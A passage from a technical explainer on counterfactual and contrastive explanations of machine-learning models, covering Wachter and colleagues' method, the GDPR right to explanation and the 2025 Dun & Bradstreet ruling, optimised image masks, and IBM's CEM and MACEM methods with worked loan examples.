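A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant to the prediction. The white students' counterfactuals under scaled L1 left race unchanged, but in the first run, where race could take any value, it changed for all three of them. It moved towards the code for black when the prediction had to fall, and away from it when the prediction had to rise. Those values were meaningless as descriptions of a person, but they showed that the model depended on race, which the scaled L1 counterfactuals did not. If a model never receives race as an input, its counterfactuals can't change race, even if the model relies on a postcode that is a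 good guide to it.

Wachter and colleagues add that dependence on race does not prove illegal discrimination, because the law sometimes accepts a justification. They also think that statistics over many decisions are better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### The legal argument and the 2025 judgment

Wachter and colleagues' paper was also a response to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018. They argued that the regulation gave people no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, and recitals are not binding. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general description of the system, like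 those in privacy notices. Article 22 lets people contest certain fully automated decisions but does not entitle them to the reasons.

Other lawyers disagreed at the time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles thought the debate was misframed because the rights together required an explanation in practice.

Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway, after favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, and whether or not a human was involved. A counterfactual could help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later. An applicant who learns that a low income led to a loan refusal can check whether the lender had the right figure, instead of searching through all the data it holds. The organisation would not have to reveal its code, its weights or anyone else's data. It would need to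 compute the counterfactual when it made the decision, or keep a copy of the model. It could also promise to approve anyone who met the stated terms within a set period.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information indicating that her credit was very good, but declined to disclose more, citing trade secrets.

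The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. This is a broader right than Wachter and colleagues had thought the law gave. The Court also ruled out giving people a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible.

Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The Court wrote that, for profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the customer how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This wording leaves the decision to the Austrian court and does not require the smallest variation or any particular method. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses the equally cautious phrase "could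 in particular be appropriate". A lender might try to comply by giving a slope instead of a counterfactual, for example by stating that each extra 0.1 of income adds 0.2 to the score.

Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, nonetheless read the paragraph as pointing to counterfactual explanations. They see a risk because the company that builds the model also chooses which counterfactuals to show, and outsiders can't easily check that choice. The refused applicant's lender could truthfully report "savings up 1" without mentioning that half as much extra income would also be enough. A company could likewise keep race out of its explanations by penalising changes to race heavily enough, as long as other changes could reach the target. Langenbucher and Bauer suggest that a neutral body with access to the model should produce the explanations.

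Where trade secrets are at issue, the judgment requires a company to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not put trade secrets first as a general rule. The Court had already widened the scope of the law in the SCHUFA case of 2023. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) recounts that the ruling gave "decision" a broad meaning in credit scoring. Langenbucher and Bauer explain that, under this ruling, producing the score can itself count as an automated decision, even when another company acts on it.

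Scholars are still divided over whether the GDPR contains a full right to an explanation or a limited right to be informed, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). The law may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including to Article 22. A draft compromise between the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and that talks can start when the European Parliament settles its own.

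### Optimised masks for images

Changing each pixel by a different amount is a poor way to explain an image classifier, because the smallest change that alters the class is often too faint to see. Researchers who attack classifiers look for the same kind of change. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi instead fixed in advance how to remove information from an image and optimised where to remove it.

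Their *mask* m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel stays as it is, at 0 a blurred version replaces it, and values in between mix the two. If x̃ is the blurred image and f is the model's probability for the original class, the mask minimises

f(m·x + (1 − m)·x̃) + λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · (roughness of m).

The first term falls as the model's probability for the class falls. The second penalises the total amount of blurring, much as Wachter and colleagues penalise distance. In one example, blurring a small region of a photograph of a flute lowered the model's probability for "flute" from over 0.99 to under 0.001. Fong and Vedaldi also described the opposite problem, in which the mask keeps as little of the image as possible while the model still recognises the class.

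The third term penalises roughness, which measures how much neighbouring mask values differ. Without it, the optimiser tends to exploit flaws in the network by picking scattered specks and wisps that change this particular network's output but correspond to nothing a person would recognise. Deleting 49 pixels as a seven-by-seven block creates 28 borders between deleted and kept pixels, while deleting 49 isolated pixels creates 196, so the isolated pixels incur seven times the penalty. Fong and Vedaldi also optimised the mask on a coarse grid and shifted the image slightly at random during the search, so that a mask that worked only at one exact position would score badly.

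Smoothing makes masks easier to read and more plausible, but somewhat less faithful to the network. Some networks respond to scattered specks, and a smooth mask will hide that response.

The size of the mask also depends on λ₁ and λ₂, which have no natural values. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) removed the need to choose them in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They fixed the area of the mask, for example at 5% of the image, and searched for the mask of that area that kept the class score highest. To enforce the area, they sorted the mask's values and penalised any difference from a template of 95% zeros followed by 5% ones. This penalty also pushes each value towards 0 or 1. They allowed only smooth masks, so they no longer needed a penalty for smoothness. Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest region that keeps the score above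 a chosen level. The user still has to choose that level, but its meaning is clear.

### Relaxing a yes-or-no choice

A pixel can be partly blurred, so a mask value of 0.4 is acceptable, but many inputs have no intermediate state. Wachter and colleagues handled race by solving the problem once for each of its two values. With 20 yes-or-no features, this approach would require 2²⁰ runs, about a million. The usual workaround is to let each feature vary between 0 and 1 during the search, so that gradients exist, and round the values at the end.

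*Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei, 2026) applies this device to *hypergraphs*, networks in which one link, called a hyperedge, can join any number of members. For example, each research paper could be a hyperedge that joins all its authors. A neural network classifies each member, perhaps by field of research, using a table of ones and zeros that records who belongs to which hyperedge. The counterfactual is the smallest set of deletions that changes one member's class.

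Their method multiplies the entries in the table by a mask, whose values are kept between 0 and 1 by a *sigmoid*, a function that maps any number into that range. The search minimises the log-probability of the original class plus β times the L1 size of the edit. Once the class changes, the first term switches off and the search only shrinks the edit. At the end, mask values below 0.5 become deletions and the rest return to 1. One variant removes the author from individual papers, and the other deletes whole papers, including other people's papers that indirectly affect the author's classification.

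Rounding can undo the result. If weakening two memberships to 0.6 was enough to change the author's class, rounding returns both to 1 and restores the original class. If they were weakened to 0.4, rounding removes both, which is a larger change than the search tested and may be more than was needed to change the class. The rounded version therefore needs to be tested on the model before anyone offers it as an explanation.

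## 2018: what must be present and what must be absent

Wachter and colleagues' method can raise some features and lower others in the same answer, so it might change the diagnosis from flu to pneumonia by adding chills and removing the cold. The *Contrastive Explanations Method* (CEM), from Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM Research and the University of Michigan, runs two separate searches instead. In the flu example, one search would find the pertinent positive (the cough, cold and fever) and the other would find the pertinent negative (the sputum and chills).

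### One search only adds, the other only keeps

The search for a pertinent negative adds δ to the original input x₀, and the model classifies x₀ + δ. The search can't lower any feature's value, because if it could also erase pixels, its answer would no longer be a list of absent things. For example, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3 turns it into a 5, so the image is a 3 partly because that line is missing.

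In the search for a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that is kept. The model classifies δ alone, with everything else set to its base value, which is zero for these digits. Pixels can stay the same or get dimmer, but not brighter. Otherwise the search could produce a neater 3, which would explain nothing about the original.

A pertinent negative differs from the negative weight that LIME might give a feature. A negative weight usually marks something in the input that counts against the prediction, such as a symptom that is unusual in flu, whereas the absence of chills counts in favour of flu. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that someone who asks why the model chose a class mainly wants the evidence for it. They expect pertinent negatives to help most when two classes are similar. Flu and pneumonia differ in a few symptoms, but a microwave and an aeroplane differ in so many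 ways that a list of absences would overwhelm the reader.

The refused loan applicant shows a weakness in the idea of a pertinent positive. With income and savings both at zero, the lender's score is −3, which is still a refusal, so nothing needs to be present to keep the decision. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, point out that this can happen whenever the model gives the blank input the same class as the original, and suggest reporting only the pertinent negative in such cases. The pertinent positive is more useful for an approved applicant with an income of 1.5 and savings of 1, because the income alone brings the score to exactly zero.

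### The two objectives

For the pertinent negative, CEM minimises

c · f⁻(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²,

where f⁻(δ) = max{ S₀(x₀ + δ) − S₁(x₀ + δ), −κ }.

S₀ is the model's score for the original class and S₁ is the highest score of any other class. For the pertinent positive, it minimises

c · f⁺(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²,

where f⁺(δ) = max{ S₁(δ) − S₀(δ), −κ }.

The two scores have swapped places because the original class must now have the highest score. The user sets the weights c, β and γ and the margin κ, or the algorithm searches for them.

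The first term is a *hinge loss*. In the search for a pertinent negative, it falls as another class's score rises relative to the original class's, and stays constant once that class leads by κ, so a larger κ requires a more decisive change of class. Unlike Wachter and colleagues' squared gap, the hinge loss does not penalise a score for going past the target.

It also reaches the boundary at a finite weight. Suppose refusal has a constant score of 0 and approval has the lender's usual score, so the refused applicant starts with a loss of 1. With κ = 0, β = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the best change is 0.05 more income, which leaves the score at −0.9. At c = 1, it is 0.41 more income and 0.18 more savings, which brings the score to exactly zero. Every c above 0.46 gives this same change.

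Any other class is acceptable for S₁, so the person asking does not choose the foil. CEM contrasts the prediction with whichever class it can reach with the smallest change.

The next two terms form the elastic net. Its L1 part favours changing few features, while its squared part favours spreading the change over several. With β = 0.1, the applicant's change is a mixture close to the L2 solution. The change excludes savings only when β is 1 or more, and it is then an increase of 0.5 in income.

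For a pertinent positive, the elastic net penalises what stays, so it can weaken features that the explanation is supposed to keep. For the approved applicant, the objective with β = 0.1 keeps an income of 1.21 and savings of 0.58, although the original income alone would have been enough. Artelt and Hammer noticed similar shrinkage in the first step of their own method, which minimises the L1 norm of what stays, and added a second step that moves the remaining features back towards their original values.

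The last term uses an *autoencoder* (AE), a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. After training on real digits, it reconstructs realistic digits well and odd ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the changed image is implausible. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 100 when they used the autoencoder and to 0 when they did not. At 100, an error of 0.1 in one pixel adds 1 to the objective. Turning a black pixel fully white adds 1.1 through the elastic net, so changing extra pixels can easily lower the total if it makes the image more realistic.

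For the digits, the pertinent positives found with the autoencoder contained all the pixels found without it, plus others. In one image of a 2, the explanation grew from a small part of the tail to a thicker tail and a longer piece of the curve. The larger explanation looks more like a 2, but it contains more pixels than the network needs to classify it as one.

### Projected FISTA

The L1 penalty has a sharp corner at zero, and ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across it without landing on it. CEM uses a solver that can set a feature to exactly zero, called the *fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (FISTA). The solver, the hinge loss and the elastic net all come from an attack on image classifiers that Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) presented in *EAD*. For a pertinent negative, with pixels scaled so that additions lie between 0 and 1, the search runs as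 follows:

1. Start with no change, δ = 0, and a second point y = 0.
2. **Gradient step.** From y, move a short distance α in the direction that most reduces the objective, leaving out the L1 term.
3. **Shrinkage.** Move every entry towards zero by a threshold, and set any entry smaller than the threshold to zero.
4. **Projection.** Replace negative entries with 0 and entries above 1 with 1. The result is the new δ.
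5. **Momentum.** Place the next y a little beyond the new δ, by adding k/(k + 3) times the difference between the new δ and the previous one, where k counts the steps so far. Project y in the same way.
6. Return to step 2, for 1,000 steps.
7. From all the δ that changed the class, keep the one with the smallest elastic net penalty.

Suppose the gradient step gives three pixels the values (0.42, 0.07, −0.15), and the threshold is 0.1. Shrinkage turns them into (0.32, 0, −0.05), removing the weak change to the second pixel. Projection then sets the negative entry to zero, since a pertinent negative cannot darken a pixel, and leaves (0.32, 0, 0). If the first pixel's value was 0.20 one step earlier and k is 3, momentum adds half of the 0.12 increase, so the next gradient step starts from 0.38.

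The right value of c depends on the model and the input, so CEM runs the search nine times, starting at c = 0.1. If no δ changes the class, it multiplies c by ten. If one does, it lowers c by averaging, which gives the penalties more weight and allows a smaller change. It keeps the best result from all nine rounds. The rounds take 9,000 gradient steps for each half of the explanation, or 18,000 in total.

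The update formula in the CEM paper uses a larger threshold than standard FISTA, which would make the answers sparser. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009), which introduced FISTA, sets the threshold to the L1 weight multiplied by the step size. With CEM's settings of β = 0.1 and an initial step size of 0.01, that threshold would start at 0.001. The CEM formula instead uses β itself, 0.1, at every step, which has the same effect as an L1 weight of 10 at the start and a larger weight as the steps get shorter. For the refused applicant, a solver that followed the formula literally would change income alone, whereas the minimum of the stated objective changes income and savings.

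Beck and Teboulle proved that FISTA's error after k steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/k², versus 1/k without momentum. Taking ten times as many steps therefore cuts the error bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The proof covers only convex functions, where any local minimum is also the lowest point. A neural network's score is generally not convex, so CEM may return a change larger than necessary.

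Artelt and Hammer also warn that CEM's explanations can be very sensitive to the penalties. The CEM paper did not analyse how its results depend on c, β and γ, and a reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted it, complained about this. Seldon's *CEM*, the documentation for a widely available implementation, advises users to test the default values on their own problems.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

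Dhurandhar and colleagues first explained a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Many of the pertinent negatives make immediate sense, such as the line across the top that turns a 4 into a 9 or the loop that turns a 1 into a 6. The pertinent positives are less clear, and one NIPS reviewer found them much harder to interpret. Artelt and Hammer later had a similar problem with a simpler classifier and another set of digits. Their sparsest pertinent positives were implausible and often contained very few pixels or none.

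The comparison with other methods on digits was purely visual. LIME marked most of each digit, because it worked with superpixels. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes a network's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. It gave finer pictures, which mostly agreed with the pertinent positives. Dhurandhar and colleagues judged CEM's explanations more informative and thought the autoencoder improved them, but they did not test either judgement with other people.

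The second experiment used a large company's invoices, which its approval team had labelled as low, medium or high risk. A network predicted the label with 91.6% accuracy from tens of warning signs and reassuring facts. One low-risk invoice came from a registered vendor with a recognised business number, and those two facts were the pertinent positive. The pertinent negative was a vendor in a high-risk country. An expert agreed that such a vendor would have raised the risk, because the invoice was already for a large amount.

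A medium-risk invoice could have been reclassified as low or high risk. CEM found that high risk was closer, and the pertinent negative it returned was the vendor's absence from a list of forbidden parties. This is useful to someone checking for fraud, but a vendor who wants a low-risk rating would have needed the contrast with low risk.

Experts reviewed 45 invoices, 15 from each class, and said whether each explanation was suitable.

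| Method | Accepted pertinent positives | Accepted pertinent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | none produced |
| LIME | 86.6% | none produced |

The evidence that CEM did better is weak. Each of the 45 invoices accounts for 2.2 percentage points, so CEM led LRP by about one invoice and LIME by fewer than two. The margin of error on a 90% share is roughly nine points. Three of the published figures (90.3%, 94.7% and 88.2%) do not correspond to a whole number of invoices, and the paper does not explain why.

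The comparison with LIME and LRP was also indirect. Neither method looks for a minimal sufficient set, so Dhurandhar and colleagues used the features those methods weighted positively as a stand-in. They found no good stand-in for pertinent negatives, so the 94.7% figure has no comparison. An expert's approval shows that an explanation sounds right, but it does not show that the network relied on those features. One NIPS reviewer remarked that the experts seemed to like everything the algorithm showed them.

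The third experiment used brain scans from 147 people with a diagnosis of autism and 146 without one. Each scan was represented as a table of correlations between the activity of 200 brain regions. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined CEM's explanations for ten people, five of whom the model had classified as autistic. In four of those five, the pertinent positives mostly involved the brain's visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was roughly reversed in the other five people. LRP picked out the visual network in two of the five people classified as autistic, compared with four for CEM.

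The paper treats the pattern as a success because it agreed with earlier research on autism. But the network classified only 61% of people correctly, and guessing would have been right about half the time. A faithful explanation of such a weak classifier might well disagree with that research, so agreement is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also report 100% validity on all three data sets, meaning that the pertinent positives always kept the class and the pertinent negatives always changed it. The algorithm guarantees this whenever it returns an answer, because it discards every δ that fails the test. The figure therefore shows that the search always found a δ that passed, but it doesn't measure whether the changes were the smallest possible.

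### The autoencoder penalty on tables

*CARLA* (2021), a software library and benchmark, independently tested CEM on census income data and credit records. CEM changed the class every time, took about one second per explanation and had the lowest L1 distances among the methods that treat features as independent. But its explanations contained an average of about four to five and a half redundant changes, which the benchmark could reverse without altering the model's decision.

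CARLA also tested a version with a penalty based on a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), an autoencoder that can generate new examples. The table shows the results for two types of classifier. "Support" is the fraction of the five data points nearest to the counterfactual that receive the same prediction as it does.

| Data and classifier | Redundant changes, without and with penalty | Support, without and with penalty |
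|---|---|---|
| Census, neural network | 3.96, 9.68 | 0.26, 0.12 |
| Census, logistic regression | 3.98, 10.05 | 0.20, 0.43 |
| Credit, neural network | 5.46, 8.40 | 0.95, 1.00 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 5.07, 8.54 | 0.74, 1.00 |

The penalty made the explanations less sparse in all four cases. In three of them, it moved the counterfactual closer to data points with the desired prediction, but for the neural network on census data it moved it further away. So a penalty meant to keep results near real data does not reliably do so for tabular data, and it adds several unnecessary changes.

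### Adding make-up instead of pixels

CEM's definition of adding fails for colour photographs. Their backgrounds can be any colour, so no single pixel value can serve as the base value. Brightening a dark object against a white wall would count as an addition under CEM's rule, even if it made the object vanish.

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, replaced pixels with named attributes. For photographs of celebrities, they trained 11 small classifiers to measure attributes such as heavy make-up, high cheekbones and a fringe. An addition now means raising some of these measurements without lowering any. If gᵢ is the measurement of attribute i and x is the new image, the objective for a pertinent negative contains the penalty

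γ Σ max{ gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x), 0 }.

With γ = 100, lowering the fringe measurement from 0.9 to 0.4 adds a penalty of 50, while raising it adds no penalty under this term. A second penalty can limit the total strength of the attributes. To keep the faces realistic, the search varies the input of a *generative adversarial network*, which has learned to produce convincing photographs. Other terms keep the new face close to the original. FISTA's shrinkage step no longer applies because the L1 penalty now acts on the output of several networks. Luss and colleagues therefore used plain subgradient descent, again for nine rounds of 1,000 steps.

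Luss and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted faces by age, sex and whether the person was smiling. For one young smiling man, the choice of penalty changed both the explanation and the foil. One search added make-up, a fringe and a second hair colour, and the result was an old smiling woman. When they penalised the number of attributes instead, one addition was enough, and the result was a young man who was not smiling.

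The method can also remove attributes despite its rule against doing so, because the rule is only a penalty, which gains elsewhere in the objective can outweigh. One of the published pertinent negatives removes a fringe. The attribute names are not always reliable either. The classifier for "oval face" was right on only 63.7% of test images, yet two of the five main examples use an oval face as part of the explanation. Where no labels existed, as with photographs of skin lesions, Luss and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder and picked out dimensions that seemed to control size, roundness, darkness or the border. One explanation was that the model would have classified a melanoma as a harmless mole if the lesion had been rounder, which fits the medical description of melanomas as asymmetrical.

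The pertinent positives were still parts of the original photograph. On faces, they contained an average of 16 of about 200 superpixels, and the model always gave them the original class. LIME selected an average of 75, and its selections kept the class only 30% of the time. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a heat map of an image, selected 18 and also kept the class 30% of the time. As with CEM, the perfect score follows from the search itself. On skin lesions, LIME's selections also kept the class every time, but they were larger.

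Luss and colleagues then asked 200 people who worked in information technology to rate explanations of the face classifier. The participants rated the contrastive explanations slightly higher than those from LIME and Grad-CAM. When half of the participants rated the two parts separately, the pertinent negatives accounted for most of that difference, and the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. But the pertinent negatives named the missing attributes in words, while the other methods only highlighted parts of a picture, so the participants may have preferred them for the words rather than for the contrast.

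## 2019: contrastive explanations from queries alone

CEM cannot explain a random forest, because its solver follows gradients and decision trees have no useful ones. It also cannot explain a neural network that users can only query through a remote service. The first limit was serious because tree ensembles are among the best models for tabular data. In 2019 Dhurandhar and colleagues addressed both limits with the *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations Method* (MACEM), which finds pertinent positives and pertinent negatives, as CEM does, but only needs to query the model.

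Each query has to return the model's probability for every class, or a similar score, because the predicted class alone would not show which small changes had helped.

Experts in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and utilities had told the team that they wanted to explain models on a private cloud. These experts were moving away from surrogate models such as LIME, which did not meet their regulatory standards. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Models* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) first described the method, with only preliminary results. The 2019 preprint added the main experiments, and a journal version, *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Classification Models* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2024), followed.

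### Base values for incomes and jobs

CEM used zero as the base value of every feature, but an age of zero does not mean that a person's age is missing. MACEM lets the user set a base value and a range of allowed values for each feature. If the user sets no base value, MACEM uses the median for numerical features and the *mode*, the most common value, for categorical ones.

The median income hardly changes if a few people earn millions. If most people have never defaulted on a loan, the median number of defaults is zero, as it should be, while the mean is above zero. For categorical features, Dhurandhar and colleagues reason that rare values are informative. Most people in a set of health records do not have cancer, so a record of cancer stands out.

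Let b be the list of base values, x₀ the original input and x the changed one. The search for a pertinent positive may bring each feature closer to its base value but not take it further away:

|x − b| ≤ |x₀ − b|.

The search for a pertinent negative has the opposite constraint, |x − b| ≥ |x₀ − b|. With CEM's hinge loss written as f⁺ or f⁻, the two searches minimise

c · f⁺(x) + β‖x − b‖₁ + ‖x − b‖₂² − γp(x) for the pertinent positive, and

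c · f⁻(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂² − γp(x) for the pertinent negative.

The last term, p(x), estimates how probable such an input is in real data. It replaced the autoencoder penalty in the 2018 version. The team set γ to zero in all its experiments, so it never tested whether this term makes the explanations more plausible.

One of the paper's examples is a rejected application from the German Credit data. The pertinent positive was that the model would still have rejected it if the person had not needed a co-applicant and had owed less on credit cards. The pertinent negative was that the model would have accepted it if the person had had more money in their current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

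### When the base values get in the way

Suppose the lender's median applicant has an income and savings of zero on the standardised scales. The refused applicant is above the median on both, so moving away from the base values means earning or saving more. MACEM's pertinent negative is therefore the same as CEM's. The pertinent positive is also empty, as with CEM, because the median applicant scores −3 and would be refused too.

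The pertinent positive stays empty for any κ up to 3. Above that, refusal must win by a larger margin than it does for the median applicant, so if c is large enough, the search pushes income and savings below the median. The constraint allows this because it limits only a feature's distance from the base value, not the direction. The pertinent positive would then contain a low income that the applicant does not have.

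Empty pertinent positives are probably common with these base values. An input made of medians and modes is fairly typical, so the model will often put it in the largest class. When it does and κ is 0, every member of that class has an empty pertinent positive. In the German Credit data, where 525 of the 750 applications in one training set were good, this could affect most of the approved applicants. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem for images, since a model may classify a blank image with high confidence.

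The constraint on pertinent negatives causes more trouble for someone who wants advice. Suppose an applicant has four outstanding loans, the median is one, and the lender would approve anyone with three. Paying off one loan would be enough, but MACEM cannot suggest it because it moves the feature towards its base value. Or suppose an applicant's income is 0.3 below the median and a rise of 0.1 would be enough. The formula only permits rises of at least 0.6, which put the income at least as far above the median as it was below. The solver's projection step would also reset a rise of 0.1 to the starting point.

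A user could avoid this by choosing base values from the least favourable end of each scale, such as ten loans. Paying off a loan would then count as moving away from the base value. But the same base values would be wrong for explaining an approval, because the change that turns an approval into a refusal is usually in the opposite direction.

A person may not be able to act on even a permitted change. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used MACEM's objectives to explain why a neural network had denied a loan to an applicant called Alice. The network would have approved her if her score for risk markers had been 72 instead of 65, her accounts had been 68 months old on average instead of 52, and her last credit inquiry had been three months ago instead of two. She could reach that average account age by waiting,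 but it would take sixteen months.

### Estimating a slope from queries

MACEM keeps CEM's solver, FISTA, and replaces the gradient with a *zeroth-order gradient estimate*, which uses only the values of a function at nearby points. At each step of the search, it works as follows:

1. Draw q random directions, u₁ to u_q, each of length 1.
2. Move the input a small distance μ in each direction and query the model.
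3. Divide each change in the loss by μ to get the slope in that direction.
4. Multiply each direction by its slope, average the results and multiply by d, the number of features.

In symbols, with f as the function whose slope is wanted,

∇̂f(x) = (d / qμ) Σ [f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)] uⱼ.

The factor d keeps the average from being d times too small. This is the standard form, given in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2018), which the MACEM team cites for it. Both MACEM preprints include a second division by μ, presumably by mistake. With μ = 0.01, this would make every estimate 100 times too large.

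With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the slopes of the lender's score are 2 and 1. Since d/q is 1, the estimate is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), which is exact. Random directions seldom give an exact estimate. With (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the slopes are 2 and 2.2 and the estimate is about (2.96, 2.92), which makes income and savings seem to matter almost equally. Such errors average out over many random draws, but each step of the search uses only one set of draws.

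The preprint bounds the expected squared error:

E‖∇̂f − ∇f‖² ≤ O((q + d)/q) · ‖∇f‖² + O(μ²L²d²).

The O omits constant factors, and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The first term comes from the randomness of the directions and the second from the curvature of the function. A smaller μ reduces the second term, but if μ is too small, noise in the model's output outweighs the differences. No choice of μ reduces the first term. The primer's version of the bound has d/q in place of (q + d)/q, so its first term vanishes as q grows, unlike the one here.

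MACEM's experiments used 50 directions per step. For a linear score, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is exactly (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient, which gives a rough idea of how accurate the estimates could have been on the five data sets.

| Data set | Inputs | Features | Typical error, as a share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loans) | 1,000 | 20 | 62% |
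| FICO (loans) | 10,459 | 24 | 68% |
| Sky Survey (astronomy) | 10,000 | 17 | 57% |
| Vertebral Column (health) | 310 | 6 | 32% |
| Olfaction (smells of molecules) | 476 | 4,869 | 987% |

On the first four datasets, MACEM could have done better with fewer queries. Liu and colleagues note that once the number of directions reaches the number of features, changing each feature in turn estimates the gradient with less error. For German Credit, this takes 20 extra queries per step instead of 50, and the estimate is exact if the score is linear.

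Random directions are more useful when there are many features. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by fitting a model with 145 features to sort materials into conductors and insulators. After 7.3 million queries, the error rate was 15.3% with averaged random directions and 20.7% with one feature at a time, because changing features individually took many more queries per step. For the 4,869 features of the Olfaction data, a single step of that method would take nearly 5,000 queries. Using 50 random directions takes far fewer, but the resulting estimate mostly points in irrelevant directions, and its expected component along the true gradient is only about a tenth of its length.

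The search runs for 100 steps, so it needs about 5,000 queries for each half of the explanation, or 10,000 in total. Each half takes as many queries as LIME used in its timing test and far fewer than Growing Spheres needs, although Growing Spheres does not need scores. Trying several values of c would multiply the number of queries.

A fixed budget also affects the size of the final change. The primer compares solvers that change the class of a photograph using only queries. For a picture of a brambling, one solver succeeded after 7,640 queries with a change of L2 size 35.2, while another took 53,300 queries and found a change of size 8.1. Someone who stops as soon as the class changes may therefore get a change several times larger than necessary.

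Other researchers have since kept the objective and worked on improving the solver. *Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives* (2022) searches for pertinent positives and negatives of handwritten digits and small colour photographs using only queries to the model. *Optimistic Optimisation of Composite Objective with Exponentiated Update* (2022) solves the problem both with and without gradients, and samples directions whose entries are all +1 or −1.

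### Trees have no slope to estimate

The error bound assumes a smooth function, meaning that L is finite. A decision tree's output jumps, so no finite L exists and the bound does not apply. The 2018 account nonetheless claimed gradient estimates "with theoretically bounded bias" for models that include trees and forests, and Dhurandhar and colleagues repeated the phrase in a patent application. The main experiments, however, used only trees and forests.

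Suppose the lender uses a small tree, which gives a 0.8 probability of approval if income is at least 1 and 0.2 otherwise. The refused applicant's income is 0.5. With μ = 0.1, every query returns 0.2, so the estimated gradient is zero and the search for a pertinent negative stays at its starting point. With μ = 1, about a third of the random directions take income to 1 or more. The estimated gradient averages 0.33 for income and zero for savings, so the search moves towards higher income.

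So the method can work on trees only if μ is large enough to reach across a split. It then follows the slope of a blurred version of the tree, in which each output is an average over the surrounding inputs. If μ is too large, the blur can hide a narrow region where the decision changes. The team chose its remaining settings by cross-validation, presumably including μ. A forest is easier than a single tree because it has many small jumps in different places.

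Pertinent positives depend less on the estimate because the elastic net pulls the input towards its base values regardless of the model's output. The solver keeps the best point that still has the original class. Dhurandhar and colleagues observe that most early moves in the search for a pertinent negative leave the class unchanged, so the solver has fewer candidates to choose from.

### Turning categories into numbers

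Job types and loan purposes have no natural order, so it is unclear what a small step in a random direction would mean. MACEM has two ways to deal with them. The *frequency map* places the values of a category on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how rare they are. A value that occurs c times gets the position

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1),

where c_max is the count of the most common value. If A occurs 11 times, B six times and C once, their positions are 0, 0.5 and 1. The search moves along this scale as if it were a number, and MACEM rounds to the nearest position before each query. Anything below 0.25 becomes A, and anything above 0.75 becomes C.

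Dividing by c_max − 1 keeps values of similar frequency close together. If a feature's two values occur 50 and 49 times, their positions are 0 and 0.02. Rescaling the positions to always span 0 to 1 would have put them at 0 and 1, as far apart as two values that occur 50 times and once.

This has odd consequences for what counts as a small change. In data on 50 men and 49 women, changing a man's sex moves the sex feature by only 0.02, while changing his job from the most common to the rarest might move the job feature by 1. The elastic net therefore penalises the change of sex very little. For a woman, the opposite change is not allowed, because it moves towards the base value. Pertinent negatives therefore could never show that a lender refused women whom it would have approved as men. Two values with the same count also share a position, so rounding cannot distinguish them.

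Rounding also creates flat stretches. Starting from A, the search has to move by more than 0.25 before the model's input changes, so even a smooth neural network's output changes in steps across its categorical features, as a tree's does.

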